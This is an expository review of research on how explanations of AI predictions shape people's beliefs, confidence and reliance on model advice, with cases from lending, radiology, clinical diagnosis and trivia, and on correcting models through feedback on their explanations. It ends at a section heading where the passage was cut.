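Bauer and colleagues worry about how this could affect hiring. If explanations occasionally show that being female counted against an applicant, recruiters who already believe women are less productive may feel vindicated and apply the belief to other jobs, while recruiters who don't share it ignore the explanations. The experiments did not test this, but the two effects they found would be enough to produce it. Someone who can manipulate explanations could also deliberately spread a false belief well beyond the decision at hand.

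### Confidence in one's own judgment

The experts who resisted the model's view of balconies might still have doubted their own skill at pricing. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations change people's confidence in their own ability, and whether that affects their choice to hand a task to a model.

The researchers measured overconfidence as a person's expected score minus her actual score. An agent who expects to price 75% of apartments correctly and manages 50% is overconfident by 25 percentage points. In both experiments, participants first saw general information about the model. One group also saw global explanations, which were charts of how each feature affected predictions across many cases, along with three worked examples. For each case, participants then chose whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to the model,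 without seeing the model's answer.

In the first experiment, 149 German real-estate agents each priced four apartments, and a price counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing. For the second, the researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers and removed inattentive participants, leaving 152. They predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans.

| | Apartments, no explanation | Apartments, explanation | Loans, no explanation | Loans, explanation |
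|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |

The agents' overconfidence fell because they expected to get 43.7% correct instead of 54.2%. Their actual scores were 14.4% with explanations and 10.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Their opinion of the model's accuracy didn't change significantly either.

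They also delegated more sensibly. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that the average error across all apartments, whether an agent or the model priced them, fell from €335,426 to €183,929. The agents would have done even better by delegating every apartment, since the model's own average error was €113,524. In the loan experiment, the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66%.

The explanations did not seem to make the agents better at pricing apartments themselves. The researchers had each agent decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing its features, and the agents' estimates for these apartments did not improve. This check used only 77 estimates, so it could have missed a modest improvement. A statistical analysis attributed about 23% of the rise in delegation to reduced overconfidence. Higher trust in the model accounted for another part, but it did not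 explain why the agents chose better cases to delegate.

Lower confidence is a drawback when people are good at the task. The researchers sorted the loans by how well a separate group had predicted them. On the harder loans, where that group was right 46.2% of the time, explanations reduced confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%, bringing it closer to the group's accuracy. On the easier loans, where the group was right 80.5% of the time, explanations reduced confidence from 69.8% to 66.2%, so people who already underrated themselves did so slightly more. Von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the working-paper version.

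Confidence fell mainly among people who said the model's approach differed from their own, and it barely changed among those who saw a close match. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the groups were based on people's own answers and might have differed in other ways.

The finding here that disagreement lowers confidence is compatible with Bauer and colleagues' finding that people dismissed explanations they disagreed with, because an agent can keep her view of balconies and still feel less sure of it. Bauer and colleagues showed people an explanation for each case, while von Zahn and colleagues gave them an overview beforehand. An overview may make it harder for people to pick out the parts they agree with, but we can't tell from these two papers whether that explains the difference in results, because the tasks differed as well.

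### The loan officer and the phone

Bauer and colleagues illustrate their question with a loan officer whose system starts to explain its predictions, revealing that it relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones. They cite only anecdotal evidence that lenders use such data, but the example is good because most people have no settled theory of how charging habits relate to debt.

Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 10%. For one applicant it is 16%, and a SHAP chart attributes four of the six extra percentage points to irregular charging.

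**What she may conclude about the model.** If the chart is faithful, charging habits raised this applicant's predicted risk compared with the average. She can't conclude from one chart that they matter as much for everyone, or that the prediction would fall by exactly four points if he charged his phone every night. She should also avoid the investors' mistake. The 16% already includes charging, so if the bank would normally lend at 16%, refusing the loan because of the long bar beside "charging" would count the habit twice.

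The chart can't tell her why phone charging is linked to repayment. Perhaps disorganised people neglect both their phones and their bills. Perhaps people who are short of money both keep old phones with failing batteries and default on their loans. Or the pattern might only reflect how the lender collected its data. The chart would look the same in each case. Charging a phone wouldn't help anyone repay a loan in any of them, so she has no grounds to advise an applicant to do it. She also has no grounds to apply the pattern elsewhere, as Bauer and colleagues imagine her doing when she judges her daughter's new boyfriend.

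People can take an explanation of a model's prediction as evidence about what causes the outcome itself. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 364 laypeople in two experiments how a friend called Tom could raise his salary. Some learned that a model had predicted a salary below £30,000, and some also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the prediction. For example, the model would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. For most of the nine features, people who saw these explanations were more willing to recommend the change to Tom. But they did not think the features predicted salaries any better than people who saw only the prediction did, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about causes in particular.

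The effect was fairly small, and it was found with counterfactual explanations, whose "if he had" wording invites a causal reading more than a bar chart does. It was also easy to reduce. When Tešić and Hahn added a note that such systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, recommendations fell to about the same level as among people who had seen no explanation. A bank could print the same note under the loan officer's chart at little cost.

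**How her earlier beliefs filter the lesson.** Imagine two officers who see the same charts, which attribute ten points of extra risk to irregular charging. One already thinks it is a bad sign worth four points. The other thinks that people who forget to charge their phones are busy and hard-working, and takes four points off. Both are confident. If they respond as the confident apartment experts did, the first moves about 45% of the way towards the chart and the second about 15%:

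- 4 + 0.45 × (10 − 4) = 6.7
- −4 + 0.15 × (10 + 4) = −1.9

The two officers began eight points apart and ended 8.6 apart. If the second officer had also moved 45% of the way, they would have ended 4.4 apart. The percentages come from apartment prices and might be quite different for credit, but they show how one explanation can move colleagues further apart. An applicant's chances would then depend more on which officer handled the file.

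The second officer may also begin to doubt her judgment and delegate applicants with odd charging habits to the model. That is sensible if the pattern is real and she has been misreading it. If the pattern is a shortcut, the explanation has lowered her confidence for no good reason.

### Short experiments and years of use

The real-estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* finished in about 12 minutes. Bauer and colleagues describe belief changes as lasting if they persisted into a later stage of the same study. Payment for accuracy gave participants a reason to think carefully, but a loan officer works for years and answers to managers and applicants, so the experiments may not predict what she will believe.

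A tool's early effect can look larger or smaller than its lasting effect. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) lists novelty and placebo effects, which can distort people's views before they settle, and the time people need to explore a system and form a mental model of it. Beliefs about a system also change with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, although the study was not about explanations.

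The evidence is mixed on whether people retain what explanations teach them about the world. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's image classification while they worked with a model and made them less uncertain, but brought no notable long-term transfer of knowledge. In an experiment on architectural styles in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, wrong explanations made people worse at the task even after the help had ended. The investors in Bauer and colleagues' study got worse in the same way. None of these studies followed professionals through months of decisions with explained predictions, so they don't show whether a working loan officer would forget the lesson about phones or become surer of it.

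In real work, people also see outcomes, which neither Bauer and colleagues nor von Zahn and colleagues showed participants during the task. Outcomes could correct a false belief, but lenders learn them slowly and only for applicants who receive loans. If the loan officer turns people down because of how they charge their phones, she will never find out which of them would have repaid.

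## Using explanations to accept or reject a model's advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by using cases whose answers they already know. An explanation should help people rely on a model appropriately if wrong outputs tend to come with reasons that look wrong.

### Two rates

Suppose a model is right about some X-rays and wrong about others. Let *a* be how often a radiologist ends up right when the model is right, and *b* how often she ends up right when it is wrong. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, then

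$$\text{her accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Under-reliance lowers *a*, and over-reliance lowers *b*.

An explanation that only makes people more compliant can raise their overall accuracy while making them much worse at catching errors. If the model is right 84% of the time, an explanation that raises *a* by 5 points adds 4.2 points to a person's accuracy, and *b* would have to fall by about 26 points to cancel that gain.

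An agreement rate, which counts how often the final answer matches the model's, is even less informative. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 X-rays right. One radiologist accepts all 80 correct outputs and rejects all 20 wrong ones. A second rejects one output in five at random, so she accepts about 64 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones. Both agree with the model 80% of the time, but if each X-ray has only two possible answers, the first gives the right answer for all 100 patients and the second for about 68.

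Trust ratings are further removed from either rate because they measure a general attitude to the system, not what someone does with a particular output. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance on the system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and points out that people can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

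### One step or two

In a one-step experiment, the person sees the case and the advice together and gives one answer. In a two-step experiment, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and can change the answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used two or more steps.

The procedure matters when someone accepts wrong advice. In a one-step experiment, the researchers can't tell whether the model misled the radiologist or whether she would have made the same mistake without it. In a two-step experiment, they have her first answer and can look only at the cases where she and the model disagreed. Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 work this way:

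- Relative AI reliance covers cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. If there are 15 of these and she switches to the right answer in 9, the rate is 60%.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If there are 12 and she keeps her answer in 9, the rate is 75%.

These measures leave out every case where the person and the model made the same mistake. An explanation might have revealed the mistake, so the measures can miss some of what a good explanation does.

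Asking for a first answer may also change how people look at the advice, because they have just committed to a diagnosis. And the first answer isn't always independent of the model. In a pilot for an apartment-pricing experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people who had seen a simple model's formula gave first estimates closer to its predictions, before they saw the prediction for that apartment. They had probably learned the formula from earlier cases. The researchers changed the procedure so that people priced every apartment before they encountered the model.

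The rate at which people accept correct advice and the rate at which they reject wrong advice often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that listed only features. But compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw examples were less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

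### When the model is about as good as the person

Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) observed that in nearly all of them, the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. In such a study, anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy.

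Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the model was about as accurate as people were. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model correctly classified 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and correctly answered 65% of the 20 logic questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the model.

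Some participants had no help, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw both of these plus an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each option.

People judging beer reviews without help were right 82% of the time. Showing them the model's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, and also highlighting the words behind the recommendation gave 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

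The averages barely changed because two effects cancelled out. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants could easily spot most of the model's errors on book reviews, so they learned to be careful with it.

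For beer reviews, participants were no more accurate with the researcher's highlights than with LIME's, even though more of them found the researcher's helpful (53% compared with 38%, in a version of the system that varied its explanations). Better explanations might even hurt accuracy. In the logic questions, the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, so even wrong recommendations came with a competent argument.

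That variable version explained only the recommended answer when the model's confidence was high, and gave reasons for each of the two most likely answers when it was low. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, but they were no more accurate overall, perhaps because doubting a recommendation doesn't reveal the right answer. They also still found it hard to catch errors the model made with high confidence.

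### When people can see the whole model

LIME's highlights only approximate the model, so the approximation may be to blame. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people the model itself, a simple weighted sum that estimated apartment prices in New York City. Rudin recommends this kind of model in place of a black box.

In the first experiment, the researchers split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its full formula or only its output. The fifth group had no model. The predictions were the same in every version, apart from one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

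People who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula had all the information needed to notice this, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't see it. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

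The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. In a later experiment with 800 people, some saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who did corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. To show such a message, a working system would need to recognise unusual cases, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do this.

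### Clinicians with a biased model

Clinicians have more knowledge and more at stake than crowdworkers pricing apartments. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

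Some predictions came from a sound model and others from models deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
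| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be chance, even though they should have made the bias visible. The harm from the biased models was much larger than the benefit from the sound one. A hospital that tests explanations only on a model that works would not discover this.

Some encouraging studies have that limitation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct, according to its limitations section. It can therefore show whether explanations raise *a*, but it does not measure *b*.

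Explanations can also lead people to reject more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to reject. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. They reasonably suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

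### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two preregistered experiments with people doing versions of their own jobs. Workers at an electronics factory judged whether products had defects (9,600 judgments), and radiologists judged whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions (5,650 judgments). Everyone had a model's help, and some also saw a heat map of where the model had detected a problem.

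The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on items with and without a defect. Heat maps raised it by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points in radiology. Both gains were statistically significant and were measured against the same kind of model without heat maps, so they did not come merely from having a model.

Explanations do not reliably help experts judge a model's advice. Jabbour and colleagues also tested professionals, and heat maps hardly helped them against bad advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could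 miss a small benefit.

A more promising difference is whether people can check the advice by looking at the highlighted area. A factory inspector can look at a highlighted solder joint and see whether it is cracked. A clinician looking at a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether it means pneumonia or heart failure. This comparison was made after the fact, and the experiments also differed in their models and in how often the advice was wrong. But it fits two broader accounts of when explanations help.

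### Whether checking is possible, and whether it is worth the effort

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept a model's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Understanding how the model reached the answer isn't enough. They think that most explanations fail this test and that many tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

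Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from people's choices about effort. They argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it costs more than it seems to be worth. A simplified version of their reasoning is that someone will check when

$$q \times s \times L > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *s* is the chance that checking would reveal and correct the error, *L* is the cost of an uncorrected error, and *c* is the cost of checking.

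Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, each error costs $20, and a check always catches the error. Checking is then worth $2 per case. People have little reason to do a check that costs $5 in time, but an explanation that reduces the cost of checking to $1 makes it worthwhile. If the model improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check is worth 20 cents, and people will sensibly stop doing it. The remaining errors will get through, which matters if some cost much more than $20.

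In these terms, Fok and Weld focus mainly on *s*, and Vasconcelos and colleagues on *c* and *L*. The accounts usually agree but imply different remedies. If people don't bother to check, a hospital can give them more time or set more serious consequences for their errors. If the explanation contains nothing that would expose an error, neither change will help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated model. Some explanations showed the path to the recommended exit. Tracing a path is much easier than finding one, and a path that runs through a wall is obviously wrong. Showing the path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, which people could solve themselves with little effort. Explanations that were harder to read reduced it less, and larger payments for correct answers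 made people rely less on wrong advice. Both accounts fit these results well, since the path made an answer both possible and easy to verify.

Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant will default, and a SHAP chart attributes much of the risk to his salary and his phone-charging habits. The loan officer can't verify the prediction, because the applicant hasn't yet had a chance to repay. But she can check the inputs. If she called his employer, she might learn that his salary was entered without the last zero, which would be a good reason to reject the advice. If all the inputs are right, though, the chart gives her no way to tell a good prediction from a bad one. Paying her more for accuracy might persuade her to study the chart longer, but Fok and Weld's account implies that this would help her little.

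How much a heat map helps a radiologist check a model's reading of an X-ray depends on what the model reported. If the model flags a small lesion and the heat map marks the place, she may need only seconds to see that the "lesion" is a blood vessel. If the model reports no lesion, the heat map has no place to mark, so she has to search the whole image to verify that answer, as she would have done without the model. Heat maps should therefore help more with false alarms than with missed disease, although missed disease may be more dangerous. Even a perfectly placed heat map won't show what caused a cloudy patch, which she may need a blood test to find out.

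The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment separate the two accounts better than these examples. A careful reader can verify the answer from the text alone, so the obstacle was the effort of checking. Each question took around a minute, and a convincing argument for the recommended answer gave people a reason to stop early. Few participants in any task reported using explanations to check the model's reasoning, and this was rarest on the logic questions, where the researchers thought checking took the most effort.

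The apartment with three bathrooms is a similar case. People could not verify its price, but they could notice that the model was ignoring the strange layout, and they did so more often when a message pointed the layout out. So an explanation or a warning sometimes only has to direct people to a reason for doubt they can recognise, even if they can't fully verify the model's advice.

### Asking for a judgment first

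An easy change is to have people answer before they see the advice. Bansal and colleagues noted that their participants saw the recommendation from the start, which made independent reasoning nearly impossible. People tend to anchor on the first answer they see. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who later saw its formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. Making their own estimates first may have led them to notice the extra bathrooms.

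In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues studied physicians who thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. Some received a model's advice with the clinical information, some received the advice after making a first diagnosis, and some received no advice. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate.

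The recordings suggest that this is because physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the system's reasons. They were also better at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice. They benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, so diagnosing first did not seem to make them stubborn.

A physician who examines the evidence before reading the system's explanation can compare its reasons with what she found. If she reads the explanation first, it may determine which evidence she examines.

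Handling advice that contradicts one's own judgment still takes some skill. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) gave 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians a diagnostic system whose advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers identified five patterns of decision-making from interviews, questionnaires and recordings of the physicians thinking aloud. The patterns differed in how physicians monitored their own reasoning, such as by asking how sure they were and why, and how they monitored the system's, such as by asking whether it could have missed something.

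A physician who disagrees with the system can check the patient's data for the source of the disagreement. Physicians who failed to do this often relied on beliefs, such as those about their own ability or the system's, or searched for information too superficially. Those who lacked confidence in their diagnosis were more likely to accept advice that contradicted it. This would be sensible if their confidence reflected their accuracy, but a hesitant physician can be right. An explanation might help her by identifying the finding on which she and the system disagree, so that she can re-examine it.

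### Cognitive forcing and its cost

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people engage with advice. They call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for procedures that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated model gave suggestions, some of which were wrong.

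The researchers compared ordinary explanations, which appeared automatically, with three designs:

- People made their own decision before they saw the suggestion.
- People waited while the system appeared to work on its answer.
- People saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

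The ratings matter in practice because people who dislike a tool may stop using it or work around it. A radiologist who must enter a diagnosis for each of 100 X-rays before seeing the model's advice could type "normal" every time. The experiment lasted one session, so it didn't measure how long people would keep cooperating. The extra time is also a problem, especially when a patient needs urgent treatment or the hospital bought the model to get through more scans.

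The accounts of checking suggest using these designs selectively. A hospital could ask a radiologist for an independent judgment where errors would be serious and she can realistically find them, and show her the advice immediately in other cases. Identifying in advance which cases need an independent judgment is difficult. The hospital could use the model's stated confidence as a guide, but errors made with high confidence would then receive the least scrutiny.

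### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. When people saw the models' default explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

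The researchers also reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, which they estimated from its internal probabilities. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The improvement came from communicating uncertainty, not from giving better reasons, and it depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

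*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the system is low. The rationale is that a sceptical user needs a reason to reconsider and will read the explanation more critically, while a trusting user would only become more compliant.

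*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to measure how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

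People may do better with evidence they can inspect themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the system's explanations tended to report relying on the system more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These are correlations, so people who were already sceptical may have looked for evidence. But if a system supplies only an explanation, sceptical people have nothing else to check.

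A trivia tournament provides the clearest recent evidence that explanations help when people can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 experienced quiz players teamed with systems built on language models. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, stated confidence and explanations of two AI teammates before choosing a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players could check these explanations by comparing the cited clues with the question.

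The players were generally good at using advice. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one AI teammate repeated their own mistake, they failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence worked little better than chance. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered about 30% to 80% of the questions correctly, so the players' error rates might differ with newer models.

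Gor and colleagues also compared which features of explanations predicted a correct answer and which persuaded players. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question predicted correctness, but players trusted explanations more when they contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. A quotation makes an explanation easier to check, but players who trust an explanation just because it contains one may never compare the quotation with the question.

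## Correcting a model through its explanations

A radiologist who notices a bad reason in a model's explanation can reject that output, but the model will use the same reason for the next patient. To prevent that, the model must be trained on her correction, which often can't be expressed as a label.

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses pneumonia, but its heat map highlights a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. If the radiologist only confirms the diagnosis, her label matches the model's output and training has nothing to correct. Labeling more X-rays won't help if every patient with a tag has pneumonia and every patient without one is healthy. She would need X-rays of healthy patients with a tag or pneumonia patients without one, and the hospital may have none.

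*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduces a small dataset with this problem. Each image has 25 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners are the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A model can therefore label every image correctly using either the corners or the top row. The researchers' network learned the corner rule every time they trained it, and no label in the dataset could have made it learn the other rule instead.

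Ross and colleagues also describe a real model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It learned to associate asthma with lower risk because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care. The recorded outcomes were accurate, so relabeling them would have made the data worse. A doctor could instead mark asthma as a bad reason for a prediction. The model would then stop rating these patients as safer because of their asthma, but it wouldn't learn that they are in more danger.

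### Editing the words an email program uses

Early experiments used email, where a single word can be a reason for choosing a folder. For *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues had 43 students help a program sort emails from the energy company Enron into folders. For each email, the program displayed the ten words that best explained its choice. Students could correct the folder, add or delete words, and give words more weight. The program started with 50 sorted emails, and each student had 40 minutes to work on another 50.

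The researchers had previously forced a model to satisfy people's changes as constraints, which either barely helped or made the model less accurate. This time they treated each student's keywords as a second classifier. This classifier found the unsorted emails whose words pointed most clearly to one folder, labeled them, and added them to the training data.

Stumpf and colleagues had usable records from 30 students. For 60% of them, keyword feedback made the model more accurate than training on correct folder labels alone. The changes in accuracy ranged from a 46% drop to a 54% improvement. With so little training data, editing one word could move most of the inbox to a different folder. Students who spent more time on each email tended to produce better models.

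*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) developed the idea further with explanatory debugging, in which the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. In the paper's example, an engineer files a colleague's message about hockey under "sports". The label alone doesn't show whether the reason was hockey or the colleague, but the engineer can make this clear by editing the list of words in the explanation.

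"Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning" (Kulesza et al., 2015) recommends explanations that are accurate and complete without overwhelming users. It also recommends that users be able to act on an explanation directly, undo any change, and see the effect of even a small one. Under these principles, the system should never ignore users' feedback.

Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, with a naive Bayes model. For each folder *c*, the model estimates the probability of each word *w* as

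$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where *F* counts how often the word appeared in that folder's training messages and *p* is a small extra count, normally 1, that keeps the probability above zero. The sums cover all the words the model knows. Users change *p* by dragging a bar on the screen.

Suppose the model's vocabulary has ten words, which appear a total of 90 times in the hockey messages, and four of those appearances are "stanley". If every word starts with a *p* of 1, the probability of "stanley" is 5/100, or 5%. Raising its *p* to 21 has the same effect as adding 20 more appearances of the word, and the probability becomes 25/120, or about 21%. EluciDebug rescales *p* as new labels are added so that the correction keeps its influence.

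Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little programming experience 30 minutes to improve the model, which had learned from only ten messages. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see and edit the explanations. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which reaches 1 when the model finds every message that belongs in a folder and includes no others.

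| | Labels only | Labels and editable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with a selected list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labeled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the model works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each action by people who could edit explanations improved the model about twice as much as each action by people who could only label messages. But when the researchers later retrained the models using every word in the messages, the label-only group did better, having labeled almost four times as many messages. The experiment mostly tested which kind of feedback works faster, since labels are enough to separate hockey from baseball. It didn't test the tagged X-ray problem, where labels can't help. The editing group received both the explanations and the editing tools, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

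### CAIPI: turning a correction into new examples

An image network has no short list of words to edit. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced explanatory interactive learning as a general framework, along with a method called CAIPI that works with any classifier. The name comes from the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the method uses LIME. It works as follows:

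1. Choose a case that is likely to be informative, often one on which the model is uncertain.
2. Predict its label.
3. Explain the prediction with LIME.
4. Show the person all three, and ask her to correct the label or mark any highlighted parts that are irrelevant.
5. Make several copies of the case for each part she marked. Change that part in the copies, but keep the label. These copies are called counterexamples.
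6. Add the case and its counterexamples to the training data, retrain the model, and start again.

If the model's label and explanation are both right, the person has nothing to correct. If the label is wrong, she corrects only the label. If the label is right but for the wrong reason, she corrects the explanation, a correction that ordinary active learning has no way to record. The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

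Counterexamples work because they remove the correlation between the irrelevant part of the input and the label. Suppose a hospital has ten pneumonia X-rays with a tag and ten healthy X-rays without one, and an expert marks the tag as irrelevant. The program then adds one copy of every image, erasing the tag from the pneumonia copies and pasting one onto the healthy copies.

| | Pneumonia | Healthy | Share with pneumonia |
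|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with tag | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Before, without tag | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| After, with tag | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After, without tag | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Pneumonia is now present in 10 of the 20 images with a tag and 10 of the 20 without one. The tag carries no information about the label, so the model has to use something else to distinguish images with pneumonia from those without it.

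If the program copies only the pneumonia X-rays, all ten images with a tag still show pneumonia, so the model can still use the tag as a shortcut. This would be an easy mistake, because a heat map of a healthy X-ray has no tag to highlight. Adding too many flipped copies is also a problem. With three per image, 30 of the 40 tagged images are healthy, so the tag starts to predict good health.

Teso and Kersting suggest several ways to change the marked part, including giving it a random value or taking the same part from another case with the same label. The second option would fail here because it would replace one pneumonia patient's tag with another's. Random values are safer but work more gradually. If half the copies have a tag, 75% of the tagged images still show pneumonia with one copy per image, and 58% do with five.

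One experiment used pictures of clothing with small added squares whose shade matched the label during training but was random in the test. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test images right. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%.

The model must also be able to express the corrected rule. On the coloured-pixel images, counterexamples had little effect on a standard linear classifier, which could keep using both rules, but they clearly changed a version that favoured using few features.

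These tests replaced the person with a program that always gave correct and complete feedback. They show that good corrections can fix a model, but not whether people would supply them.

### Penalising the wrong reasons during training

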